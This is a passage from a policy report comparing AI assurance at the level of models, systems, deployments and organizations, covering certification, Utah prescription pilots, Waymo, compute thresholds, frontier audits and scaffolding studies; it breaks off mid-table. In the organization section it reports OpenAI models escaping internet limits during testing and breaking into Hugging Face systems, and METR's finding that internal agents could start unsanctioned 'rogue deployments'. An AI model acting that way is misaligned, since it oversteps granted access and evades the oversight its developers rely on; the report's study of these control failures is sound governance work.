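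The security executive Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, raises other doubts. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor can choose which product to certify and where its boundaries lie. The vendor also picks the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on insured agents that fail, which gives them a reason to be strict. This reply is fair for failures that lead to an insurance claim, but weaker for harms that nobody insures. The choice of product may be less of a problem than it looks, since companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, according to Schellman, an accredited auditor.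 Even so, a buyer should check what the certificate covers before relying on it. AIUC itself writes that assurance doesn't guarantee safety, and acknowledges its commercial interest in selling assurance.

### Too many systems to test

The main weakness of system assurance is the number of systems to test. Suppose a vendor offers three models, four prompts and ten tools that each customer can switch on or off. This makes 3 × 4 × 2^10 = 12,288 systems. Showing with 95% confidence that one system's failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, so testing them all would take about 3.7 million trials. Changing a prompt would create new systems that need their own trials.

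The tester could instead draw a customer's configuration at random for each trial. Then 299 trials without a failure would support a limit of 1 in 100 on the average failure rate across customers. But if all 12,288 configurations were equally common, more than a hundred of them could fail every time without pushing the average above that limit, so the certificate would be accurate even though the product never worked for those customers.

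Another approach is to test only the configuration with the most tools and the fewest restrictions, assuming that every other configuration is safer. That assumption holds for a tool that sends payments, but not for one that looks up drug interactions, because the system is less safe without it.

Vendors can also share evidence about components their products have in common. Limebear says that companies building on the ElevenLabs platform start with up to 75 percent of the AIUC-1 requirements already met, and that the property site Immobiliare.it certified a voice agent in four weeks. Shared evidence saves more work on access controls and logging, which behave the same way in every product, than on the agent's behavior, which the customer's prompt can change.

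Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that only model-level tests can be repeated cheaply and compared across companies. They answer that the field has sacrificed validity for comparability, and propose running many models under a few standard scaffolds. This would make models easier to compare on properties such as help with checking, but a hospital would learn little about its own product unless that product used one of the standard scaffolds. For a particular purchase, someone still has to test the configuration on sale.

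An honest system certificate therefore covers one configuration, or a stated range of them. It also needs a rule for changes, because some parts ought to change. The earlier certificate for checker 4.2 lapsed whenever any component did, which would give the firm a reason to put off updating its database of drug interactions. That certificate also allowed a checker that flags everything. With invented details, a better version might read:

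> Medication checker 4.2 misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 severe drug interactions and flags fewer than 1 in 10 harmless orders, each with 95 percent confidence. In the test, it flagged all 2,995 orders with a known severe interaction and 80 of 1,000 harmless ones. The tester drew both sets at random from complete adult records in English. This certificate covers one configuration: model 51ab, prompt 12, output filter 3, the interaction database of March 1, read-only access to patient records, no other tools, and no memory between orders. The tester ran the test on the firm's production servers and confirmed the fingerprints of the model, prompt, filter and database. The certificate stays in force with a new edition of the database if the checker first meets both limits again on freshly drawn orders. It ends after any other change to the configuration, or after six months. It does not cover whether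 pharmacists can check a flag or what they do about it.

If a new edition of the database came out every week, the rule would require the firm to find nearly 4,000 fresh test orders each time, including 2,995 with a severe interaction that an expert had already confirmed. A firm that can't find that many would have to accept a looser limit or update less often.

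## The case for assuring the deployment

Suppose someone asks a language model for an email that mentions an urgent deadline and tells the recipient to click on a link. Marketing departments and criminals both send such emails. They differ in the web page behind the link, which the model does not have access to. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, conclude that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

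The case for assuring deployments largely starts from an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, which holds that, with a few exceptions, questions about an AI model's safety are meaningless unless a context is specified. They apply this to biological weapons too, arguing that instructions for creating pathogens are already online and that an attacker's hard problems are practical ones, such as obtaining materials and growing cells without getting infected. Most of the attacker's questions would concern ordinary synthetic biology, so preventing a model from ever helping would mean having it refuse all bioengineering questions. A model that wrote only true statements could still help a propagandist, who could have it summarize real news stories and then add the misleading context separately.

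None of these people has to trick the model into breaking its rules, so training the model to follow its rules better wouldn't stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defenses against misuse to be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For example, they recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses to counter phishing. They would keep red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, but mainly as an early warning of what real attackers will soon be able to do.

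The essay is mostly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument also applies, though less strongly, to many accidents and biased outputs, and they accept that studying models makes sense when the worry is wrong answers to medical or legal questions. Even for misuse, they allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person pictured consented.

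### Is safety sometimes a model property?

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the deployment. He argued that finding the best place takes skill and that blanket statements excluding one of them are unhelpful.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models isn't useless. They mostly discuss what information a model can have, while O'Keefe discusses where people should intervene, and the model may still be a good place to intervene even when it lacks information. Narayanan and Kapoor's correction about intimate images is an example. The model doesn't have the information needed to distinguish consensual requests from nonconsensual ones, but they call a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile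 trade-off and say developers can try to enforce it in the model.

A little algebra, which neither side uses, shows where they still differ. Say that a fraction *q* of identical-looking requests come from people who intend harm. Answering one of those does damage *h*, and refusing a harmless request loses a benefit *b*. A model that can't tell the requests apart should refuse them all if

q h > (1 − q) b

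Refusal is the better choice for nude images, where *b* is fairly small, but not for emails, where *b* is far too large. For pathogens, *h* might be so large that refusal is better even if only one request in a million is malicious. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that *h* should include only what they call marginal risk, the damage a model adds to what people could already do without it, and that *b* covers all of bioengineering.

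That reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.1 could help with known biological weapons implies a larger *h*, which supports O'Keefe's position on this kind of request. The larger *h* doesn't affect the argument about emails, because a more capable model still has no access to the web page behind the link.

Researchers have since proposed ways to use both ideas. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) distinguishes alignment, which often depends on context, from hard limits on a model's behavior that are meant to hold even when someone tries to get around them. It recommends combining controls in the training data, the weights and the surrounding software, because each fails in its own way when used alone. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the same request can be harmless or harmful,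 and proposes verifying users to supply the missing context. An attacker can easily claim to be a virologist in a prompt, but would find it harder to fake a university affiliation that somebody checks.

In the algebra, verification lowers *q* for the people who pass it, so the same model can reasonably answer them and refuse unverified users. Whether that is safe depends on how well users are verified, which is a property of the deployment.

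### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health use AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The state's agreement with Nolla runs for twelve months and relaxes state rules only for the services in Nolla's proposal (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

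That scope is narrow. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. These limits are part of the safety case, because a wrong prescription for a skin cream usually does less damage than one for a heart drug.

Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the stages as Nolla describes them:

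| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

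To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. After a severe adverse event or critical failure, Nolla must tell regulators within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription.

Each stage changes the context, C in B = f(M, S, C), even if the model and software stay the same, so evidence from one stage doesn't fully transfer to the next. In stage 1, two physicians can stop a bad prescription, so a lack of injuries is weak evidence of what would happen without them. The agreement rate is more informative, but 95 agreements in 100 cases are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true disagreement rate as high as about 10 percent. The physicians also see the AI's proposal before they judge it, and may defer to it. Planted errors, like the dummy orders in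 the hospital example, would help measure this deference.

Meeting the injury target is also weak evidence about rare harms. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would still be about a 61 percent chance of no serious reactions among 500 pilot patients (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). In stage 3, a mistake that causes no noticeable side effect has a one in ten chance of entering the monthly sample. The reviewers would need 29 such mistakes to occur to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

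An earlier Utah pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, had already led to a dispute about evidence from supervised use. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that it had heard of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that every refill needs a clinician's judgment, since a patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill and that the AI itself had to screen for side effects and interactions. The physician's review was a good reason not to stop the pilot that month, but it didn't answer the board's worry about later stages, when only a sample of the AI's renewals would be reviewed.

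The state has since tightened the rule for leaving the first stage. Doctronic previously qualified after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications needs 250 of its own, so a rarely prescribed drug can no longer advance on the record of a common one. The office also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

Utah's agreements permit a use without providing assurance. The office states that it doesn't endorse the products, and it describes an agreement as a decision that a use is worth studying under supervision. A hospital therefore can't take Nolla's agreement as proof of safety, although data from the pilot might eventually support that claim.

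### Waymo on freeways and city streets

A regulator can also withdraw permission for one setting without changing it for others. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, while the cars kept running on city streets. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department cited repeated incursions into work zones despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo said the incidents near the construction site involved no injuries or collisions.

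Assuring the deployment suits this case well. The department could restrict Waymo's cars in the setting where it had evidence of a hazard, without deciding whether they were safe in general. An average over all their trips could have hidden the problem, because only a small share of driving takes place near freeway construction. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction stays until Waymo corrects the issues.

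Correcting the faults may be awkward, however. The DMV's freeway restriction applies to Waymo's driverless testing permit as well as its deployment permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore can't use driverless trips on California's freeways to show that a repair works, and will need evidence from elsewhere, such as a closed course. If the same software drives the cars in the city, the repair will also change the unrestricted city deployment.

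The department's authority also ends at the state line. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The order covered only California, but the company paused freeway rides everywhere, Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That was sensible, since a car that misreads a work zone in Burlingame may well do so in Phoenix. But a certificate for the California deployment could not have required the pause in Phoenix, so passengers there had to rely on the company's decision.

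### A license for one purpose in one place

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes turning permissions like these into a standard, machine-readable license. An application would describe the model, its data, the actions it can take, who supervises it, how it can be shut down, and its intended use. Assessors would then score the deployment from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk, alignment with professional norms and human goals, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability.

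Each jurisdiction would set its own thresholds for each kind of use. In safety-critical settings, the rule for approval is

L_i ≥ τ_i(J, U) for every dimension i

Here L_i is the lower end of the confidence interval for score i, and τ_i is the threshold in jurisdiction J for use U. The deployment has to pass on every dimension, so a hospital couldn't make up for missing logs with excellent accuracy. The same system might qualify for scheduling appointments but not for checking medication, or in one country but not in another.

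An approved deployment would get a digitally signed certificate that states its scope, conditions and expiry date. The certificate would include a digital fingerprint of the evidence, so that nobody could replace a test report after an accident without the change being detectable. A regulator could suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, and hospitals and insurers could look up its current status.

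Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but requires every score to be above its threshold. Read literally, this would make dangerous deployments easier to approve, so a score of 100 has to mean the least harm. The scale for effects on third parties has to be reversed too. A fingerprint proves only that nobody has altered a document, which may have been wrong from the start. The hardest part is choosing meaningful thresholds, which the formula leaves to the regulators.

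California's permits for driverless cars are a formal mechanism for deciding whether a particular AI system may operate in a given context. Saparning's claim that societies have no such mechanism is therefore too strong. Utah's agreements also contain much of what the proposed certificate would, including a purpose, a jurisdiction, conditions, an end date and a way to revoke the agreement.

### Uses that nobody certifies

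All of this depends on somebody asking for permission. A developer can use a new model for its own research before release, when there is no customer's deployment to examine. Someone who steals the weights won't apply for a license, and neither will most people who download public weights. Since nobody knows who those downloaders are or what they want, nobody can fill in C.

Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is that an email scanner can catch a phishing message no matter which model wrote it or whether that model was stolen. They would also require every company that hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. An analyst who sees hundreds of queries from one account can detect misuse much more easily than a model processing a single query. But monitoring by hosts doesn't cover people who run a model on their own hardware, and society has no equivalent of an email scanner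 for a new pathogen. In both cases, evidence about the weights is more useful than any number of certified deployments.

Even where people do apply, somebody has to repeat the work for each setting. Utah has separate agreements for several prescription services. Its agreement with Legion Health, which covers psychiatric refills, requires the AI to hand over to a clinician at signs of suicidality or mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. A check for mania would add little to a service for acne. Careful rules also add work. If a company had ten groups of medications, Doctronic's new rule would require 2,500 prescriptions before all of them could advance, while the old rule required 250. A small hospital might need years to collect that much evidence, and its software could change many times in the meantime.

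### An honest deployment certificate

The earlier certificate for the hospital's medication checker gave one failure rate for all the adult wards. As with Doctronic's drugs, a good result on busy wards could hide a bad one on a quiet ward. It also left out what the hospital would do after an injury. With invented details, a better version might read:

> Hospital H uses medication checker 4.2 to help pharmacists check orders on its adult medical and surgical wards. A pharmacist decides on each flagged order. With 95 percent confidence for each type of ward separately, fewer than 1 in 100 orders with a severe interaction get past both the checker and the pharmacist. In the test, the checker and pharmacists together stopped all 299 dummy orders on the medical wards and all 299 on the surgical wards. The tester planted these at random across day, night and weekend shifts, without telling the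 pharmacists which orders were dummies. The limit holds only on shifts when no pharmacist handles more than 30 flagged orders an hour. If a missed interaction injures a patient, the hospital suspends this certificate within 24 hours and has a second pharmacist check every order until an outside reviewer has found the cause. This certificate expires after three months, or sooner if the checker, the staffing or the mix of patients changes. It does not cover other wards or hospitals, or any other use of the model.

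## The case for assuring the organization

In 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident to show what outsiders miss when they only test a model before release. The failure lay in OpenAI's own practices for containing and monitoring models it was still testing. There was no customer deployment to license, and a certificate for the released weights would have come too late.

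Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, had warned of this kind of harm. A faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road, so a check just before sale works well for cars. An advanced AI might reach the internet or manipulate its builders during development, in which case a check just before release would come after the damage. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

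### Compute thresholds and o1-mini

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws on the most capable AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Deciding whom a law should cover differs from deciding what a certificate should cover, but most of their reasons apply to both.

Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly criticize the compute threshold, which brings a model under the law once its training has used a certain number of arithmetic operations. California's bill SB 1047 set the number at 10^26, and a later amendment added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. Supporters meant this as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often use rough proxies, but they think this one is a poor measure of danger.

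Their best example dates from September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed the bill. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly fell below the threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. These models also do better when they get more time to think, which takes computing power during use. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds don't count that power. In the formula B = f(M, S, C), a training threshold measures one fact about how M was made, while the time allowed for thinking is part of S.

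A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Training compute for the leading systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that pace, a threshold set at the compute of today's largest model would be a sixteenth of the largest model's compute two years later, and the law would cover many models that are no longer near the frontier. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests a moving threshold, for example one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest. The largest model would then fall outside the law after about 20 months (6 × log₂ 10 ≈ 20), although it would be no less dangerous.

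Even counting the operations is difficult. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the computing power used to produce artificial training data, or used in a training run that crashed and restarted. If a covered model produces a better design for AI models, they would also have to decide whether the law covers every model that uses the design. States could decide these questions differently, and a company could arrange its training to stay just under the threshold. Regulators rely on the companies' own figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical means of checking them in the EU, the US or the UK.

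A law could instead name the dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for them.

Compute thresholds can still be useful. *Beyond Training* recommends them as a first screen, and a law could use one to identify companies. It would apply to any developer that had trained at least one model above 10^26 operations, and its duties would extend to everything else the developer did. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this hybrid a possible intermediate step. It would have covered o1-mini if any of OpenAI's models had crossed the threshold, so their o1-mini example is a good argument against exempting a large developer's small models, but a weaker one against using compute to identify large developers.

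### Why regulate the company?

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on spending. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow company budgets more easily than model designs, and a high threshold exempts startups.

One argument for assuring the organization is that AI developers resemble banks more than drug makers. A drug that has left the factory seldom becomes riskier because of something its maker does later, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. US law accordingly regulates drugs one at a time, but regulates many financial firms largely as institutions. The comparison with banks fits a developer that runs its models on its own servers and keeps changing them, but it fits less well once a developer has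 published the weights, because a downloaded file is more like a drug that has left the factory.

Some risks don't come from a model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or managers might quietly abolish an internal safety check. Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. A tester who examined each model separately might pass both and miss the risk of using them together.

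A rule for companies also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. If every small change to the weights or the scaffold required a new disclosure, the burden would be absurd, but any looser definition might miss a change that matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report at regular intervals any major new abilities in whatever they are training, storing or running, and report major decisions as they happen.

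They also object to regulating uses. Under a Texas bill, HB 1709, a small business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The criticism of that bill is fair, but Utah's agreement on acne prescriptions shows that permission for a use can be much narrower.

Companies might evade a spending threshold by dividing their budgets among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, since banking and labor law already treat some connected firms as one. They admit they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, whose developers would fall below any high spending threshold. They argue only that the largest developers would still need special attention.

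### Four abstraction errors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply the same perspective to audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the many contributors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper recommends that auditors treat the company as the most important level of analysis, and describes four ways examining only part of it leads to abstraction errors.

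The first is portfolio blindness, in which an audit of one system misses the developer's others. A developer has many models and systems at once, including research models, partner previews, customer-specific versions and internal tools. An auditor might correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled and never see an internal agent with much broader permissions.

Configuration drift can make an audit of a single system out of date. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot with a strict filter and no web access. The next month, the company loosens the filter and connects a search engine. The weights still have the same fingerprint, but the audit describes a system that nobody uses any more. The same error occurs if the company gives the auditor a test version that never matched the public one.

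Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out inside an agent that breaks the job into many harmless-looking steps.

The last error is a mismatch of security boundaries. A company might protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but guard the stored weights poorly. A thief who copies the weights can run them without those protections. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have lost research secrets to theft.

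To avoid these errors, they would have auditors examine a company's models, systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware records can expose gaps in the other evidence. For example, if a company can't account for a large share of its computing power, it may have trained a model the auditors don't know about.

The four errors show that a good finding about one part may not hold for the company. A hospital would also be wrong to take a clean audit of the developer as evidence about its medication checker, because a good finding about the company may not hold for each part. Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk uses need separate assessments. Their proposal covers only developers near the frontier that keep their weights private, so it omits both the firm that built the checker and the hospital that uses it.

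### AI Assurance Levels

An audit of a whole company can be a few weeks of tests or years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit supports. The level is not a safety grade, and an auditor could conclude at a high level that a company's safeguards are very poor. The costs below are their loose estimates, with very high uncertainty:

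| Level | Access | Duration and cost | Sample conclusion | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several model versions through an API, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
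| 2, moderate | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs; computing records; interviews across departments | Months; about $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this deployment | Systems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Full access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | The auditor sees all major training runs, and the computing accounts show no hidden run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware suppliers |
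| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. But they acknowledge that a level 1 audit reveals "relatively little about the company as a whole", unless the company does almost nothing besides developing the audited system. The sample conclusion for level 1 covers one system, so the audit is closer to a system certificate with some background on the company. At level 2, the auditor looks at company practices more broadly, but the sample conclusion still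 covers a single deployment. Only the level 3 example covers everything a company trains, and in January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. So the strongest reasons for choosing the company as the unit apply to audits that were not yet practical.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI or promote such assessments. Brundage's institute, AVERI, exists to promote auditing, although he writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it doesn't aim to conduct audits itself, apart from some pilot projects.

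In practice, assurance does not fit neatly into the four levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found in February that outside checks on whether companies follow their own safety frameworks remained limited, and that no standardized external audits existed. In May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally from February 16 to March 16. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

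A test of a single model could not have supported this conclusion, because the conclusion also depends on each company's monitoring and security. However, any company could have left the exercise silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company started and dropped out. Participants could also redact non-public information, and METR held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

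Charnock and colleagues want outside assessors to work inside the companies, with the kind of access employees have. In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI, but could not query the model involved. Both visits were much shorter than a level 2 audit, though some of the access was unusually deep. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessors. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the work be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

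### How quickly findings go out of date

Continuous work is expensive, and a company might hope that findings about its governance last longer than findings about its models. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, support this view. They compare audits of models, systems and governance for a company's internal auditors, who report to its board:

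| Audit | Loss of relevance over time | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High | High | High |
| System | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Low | Low | Low |
| All three together | Low | High | Medium |

Gomez and colleagues reason that people keep finding new ways to make models misbehave, while logging and access controls change more slowly, and companies seldom change who has the authority to stop a release. This is plausible, but the ratings are judgments. They did not follow audit findings over time to see how long each stayed true.

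The middle row is also easy to misread, because Gomez and colleagues use "system" to mean the technical and organizational controls around a model, such as the protection of its weights and the team that responds to incidents. Under this report's definitions, many of these controls belong to the organization. Readers can therefore infer little from the medium rating about a product like medication checker 4.2, whose maker could rewrite its prompt every week.

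A governance finding may also last because it rules out so little. "The board receives a safety report before every release" can remain true for ten years while the company replaces every model it has, because it doesn't describe what any of the models do. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and policies for handling incidents but had not patched known vulnerabilities when attackers breached it in 2017. An auditor could have certified that those policies existed both before and after the breach. How long a finding stays true doesn't show whether good processes make products safer, so that question needs separate evidence.

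Written commitments change quickly. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced twelve revisions of the safety frameworks in which seven AI developers state how they will test and control dangerous models. By Zhu's count, about 57 percent of existing commitments changed materially when a company revised its framework, and 75 percent of those changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The rate varied widely. Between December 2025 and June 2026, xAI materially changed 34 of 48 commitments, while Anthropic's update from version 3.0 to 3.1 made only five material changes to a framework with 61 commitments.

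This is only a partial test of the "low" rating. Gomez and colleagues were thinking of who makes decisions, while Zhu also counted commitments about testing methods and thresholds, which may change more often. A company can also keep following a commitment it has deleted, or stop following one it still publishes. Language models did much of the coding under Zhu's direction, and no other person checked it independently. Still, an auditor takes a considerable risk by assuming that a framework will stay the same for a year.

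Readers may not notice the changes either. Where a company published an account of its revision, a reader could not fully identify 64 percent of the material changes from it. For about half of these, the account mentioned the general type of commitment. Weakened commitments were harder to identify than strengthened ones, with 70 percent not fully identifiable compared with 52 percent. A certificate that a company "follows its published safety framework" could therefore become much less demanding while its wording stayed the same, so the certificate needs to name the edition and give the document's fingerprint.

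Brundage and colleagues propose timing checks according to how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine governance in depth once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they occur, and use automatic monitoring for settings that can change daily.

### An honest organization certificate

The earlier certificate for the software firm covered one division's release tests and customer notices. The developer of the original model would need something broader, because it also uses its models internally. METR's report offers some useful habits, such as stating the exact dates and explaining what the companies could redact. With invented details, the certificate might read:

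> From March 2 to August 28, developer D followed edition 4 of its safety framework (document fingerprint c07d) in all 11 of its model releases. The auditor randomly sampled 59 decisions to give an internal AI agent new permissions and found no breach, which gives 95 percent confidence that the company broke the framework in fewer than 1 in 20 such decisions. The auditor worked at the company throughout, reran 15 of its 60 internal safety tests with matching results, and interviewed 40 staff in four departments. The company supplied the lists of models and decisions, and the auditor could not confirm that they were complete, so this audit could have missed a hidden training run or deliberate deception. The company removed two passages as trade secrets, but neither affects the conclusions. It had no right to withdraw or change the findings. This certificate does not cover the behavior of any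 model or product. It expires after six months, or sooner if the company revises the framework, changes who can approve a release, or has a serious safety incident.

A company that often revises its framework would lose this certificate before the six months were up. It could shorten the repeat audit by publishing, as Zhu recommends, a list of every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The auditor could check the list against the old and new texts and then examine the practices that the changes affect. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies that show every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which Zhu counted 86 material changes.

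## Do findings about a model hold once it has tools and a scaffold?

The arguments for the four units depend partly on whether a model behaves the same way in a product as it does in a bare test. If a model that behaves well in a bare test also behaves well in every product, a hospital can rely on the developer's certificate, and most tests of whole systems are wasted effort. If scaffolds change behavior in ways that nobody can predict, the hospital can learn very little from that certificate. The underlying question is whether a property such as honesty or caution belongs to the weights alone or to the weights together with their surroundings.

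Philosophers have a similar dispute about dispositions, which are properties that manifest only under certain conditions. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. Fragility seems to be intrinsic, meaning that an exact duplicate of the glass would be just as fragile wherever it was. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, so exact duplicates can differ in them. One of her examples is a key's power to open a particular door. The key loses this power if a locksmith changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same.

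Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis held instead that all dispositions are intrinsic, as Seungbae Park notes in a reply that disputes McKitrick's definition and examples. A defender of their view could say that the key's real power is to turn locks of a certain shape, and that the key keeps this power when the lock changes.

Exact duplicates of an AI model are easy to find because their files have the same fingerprint. Two clinical tools built on the same weights can behave differently, which seems to support McKitrick, but the other side's reply also applies here. For a fixed context of use, let s(M, S) be the share of cases in which model M behaves safely under scaffold S. The complete list of these values, one for every possible scaffold, depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every copy of the file and corresponds to the shape of the key.

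No certificate contains the whole list. It reports one or two values, and the buyer usually wants a different one. For assurance, then, the useful question is how much the values vary between scaffolds, and there are three possible patterns:

- **Stable behavior:** s(M, S) ≈ a_M. The scaffold hardly matters, as one would expect if the property were intrinsic in the way fragility is.
- **A uniform shift:** s(M, S) ≈ a_M + b_S. Each scaffold adds or subtracts the same amount for every model, so a tester could measure b_S once and correct every model's certificate.
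- **Shifts that differ by model:** s(M, S) = a_M + b_S + c_MS. The last term depends on the particular pair, like the fit between a key and a lock. If it is large, someone has to test the pair.

### Six models under three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked each of six models up to 2,617 benchmark questions, first directly and then through three scaffolds. After exclusions, this left 60,112 scored answers. The models were the versions available in February 2026.

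BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In the sycophancy test, a user reveals their opinions and the model should not simply agree. The fourth benchmark mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, and a model loses points for answering the harmful ones or refusing the harmless ones.

The first scaffold, ReAct, lets the model reason in steps and use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. The second adds a critic, another copy of the model told to look for bias, sycophancy and errors. The first copy may then revise its answer once. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call.

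Without a scaffold, 75.9 percent of answers were safe. The ReAct and critic scaffolds each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for differences too small to matter. The map-reduce scaffold lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14 questions.

The averages make the first two scaffolds look harmless, but they hide effects that cancel out. These are the changes for each benchmark, rounded to whole percentage points:

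| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
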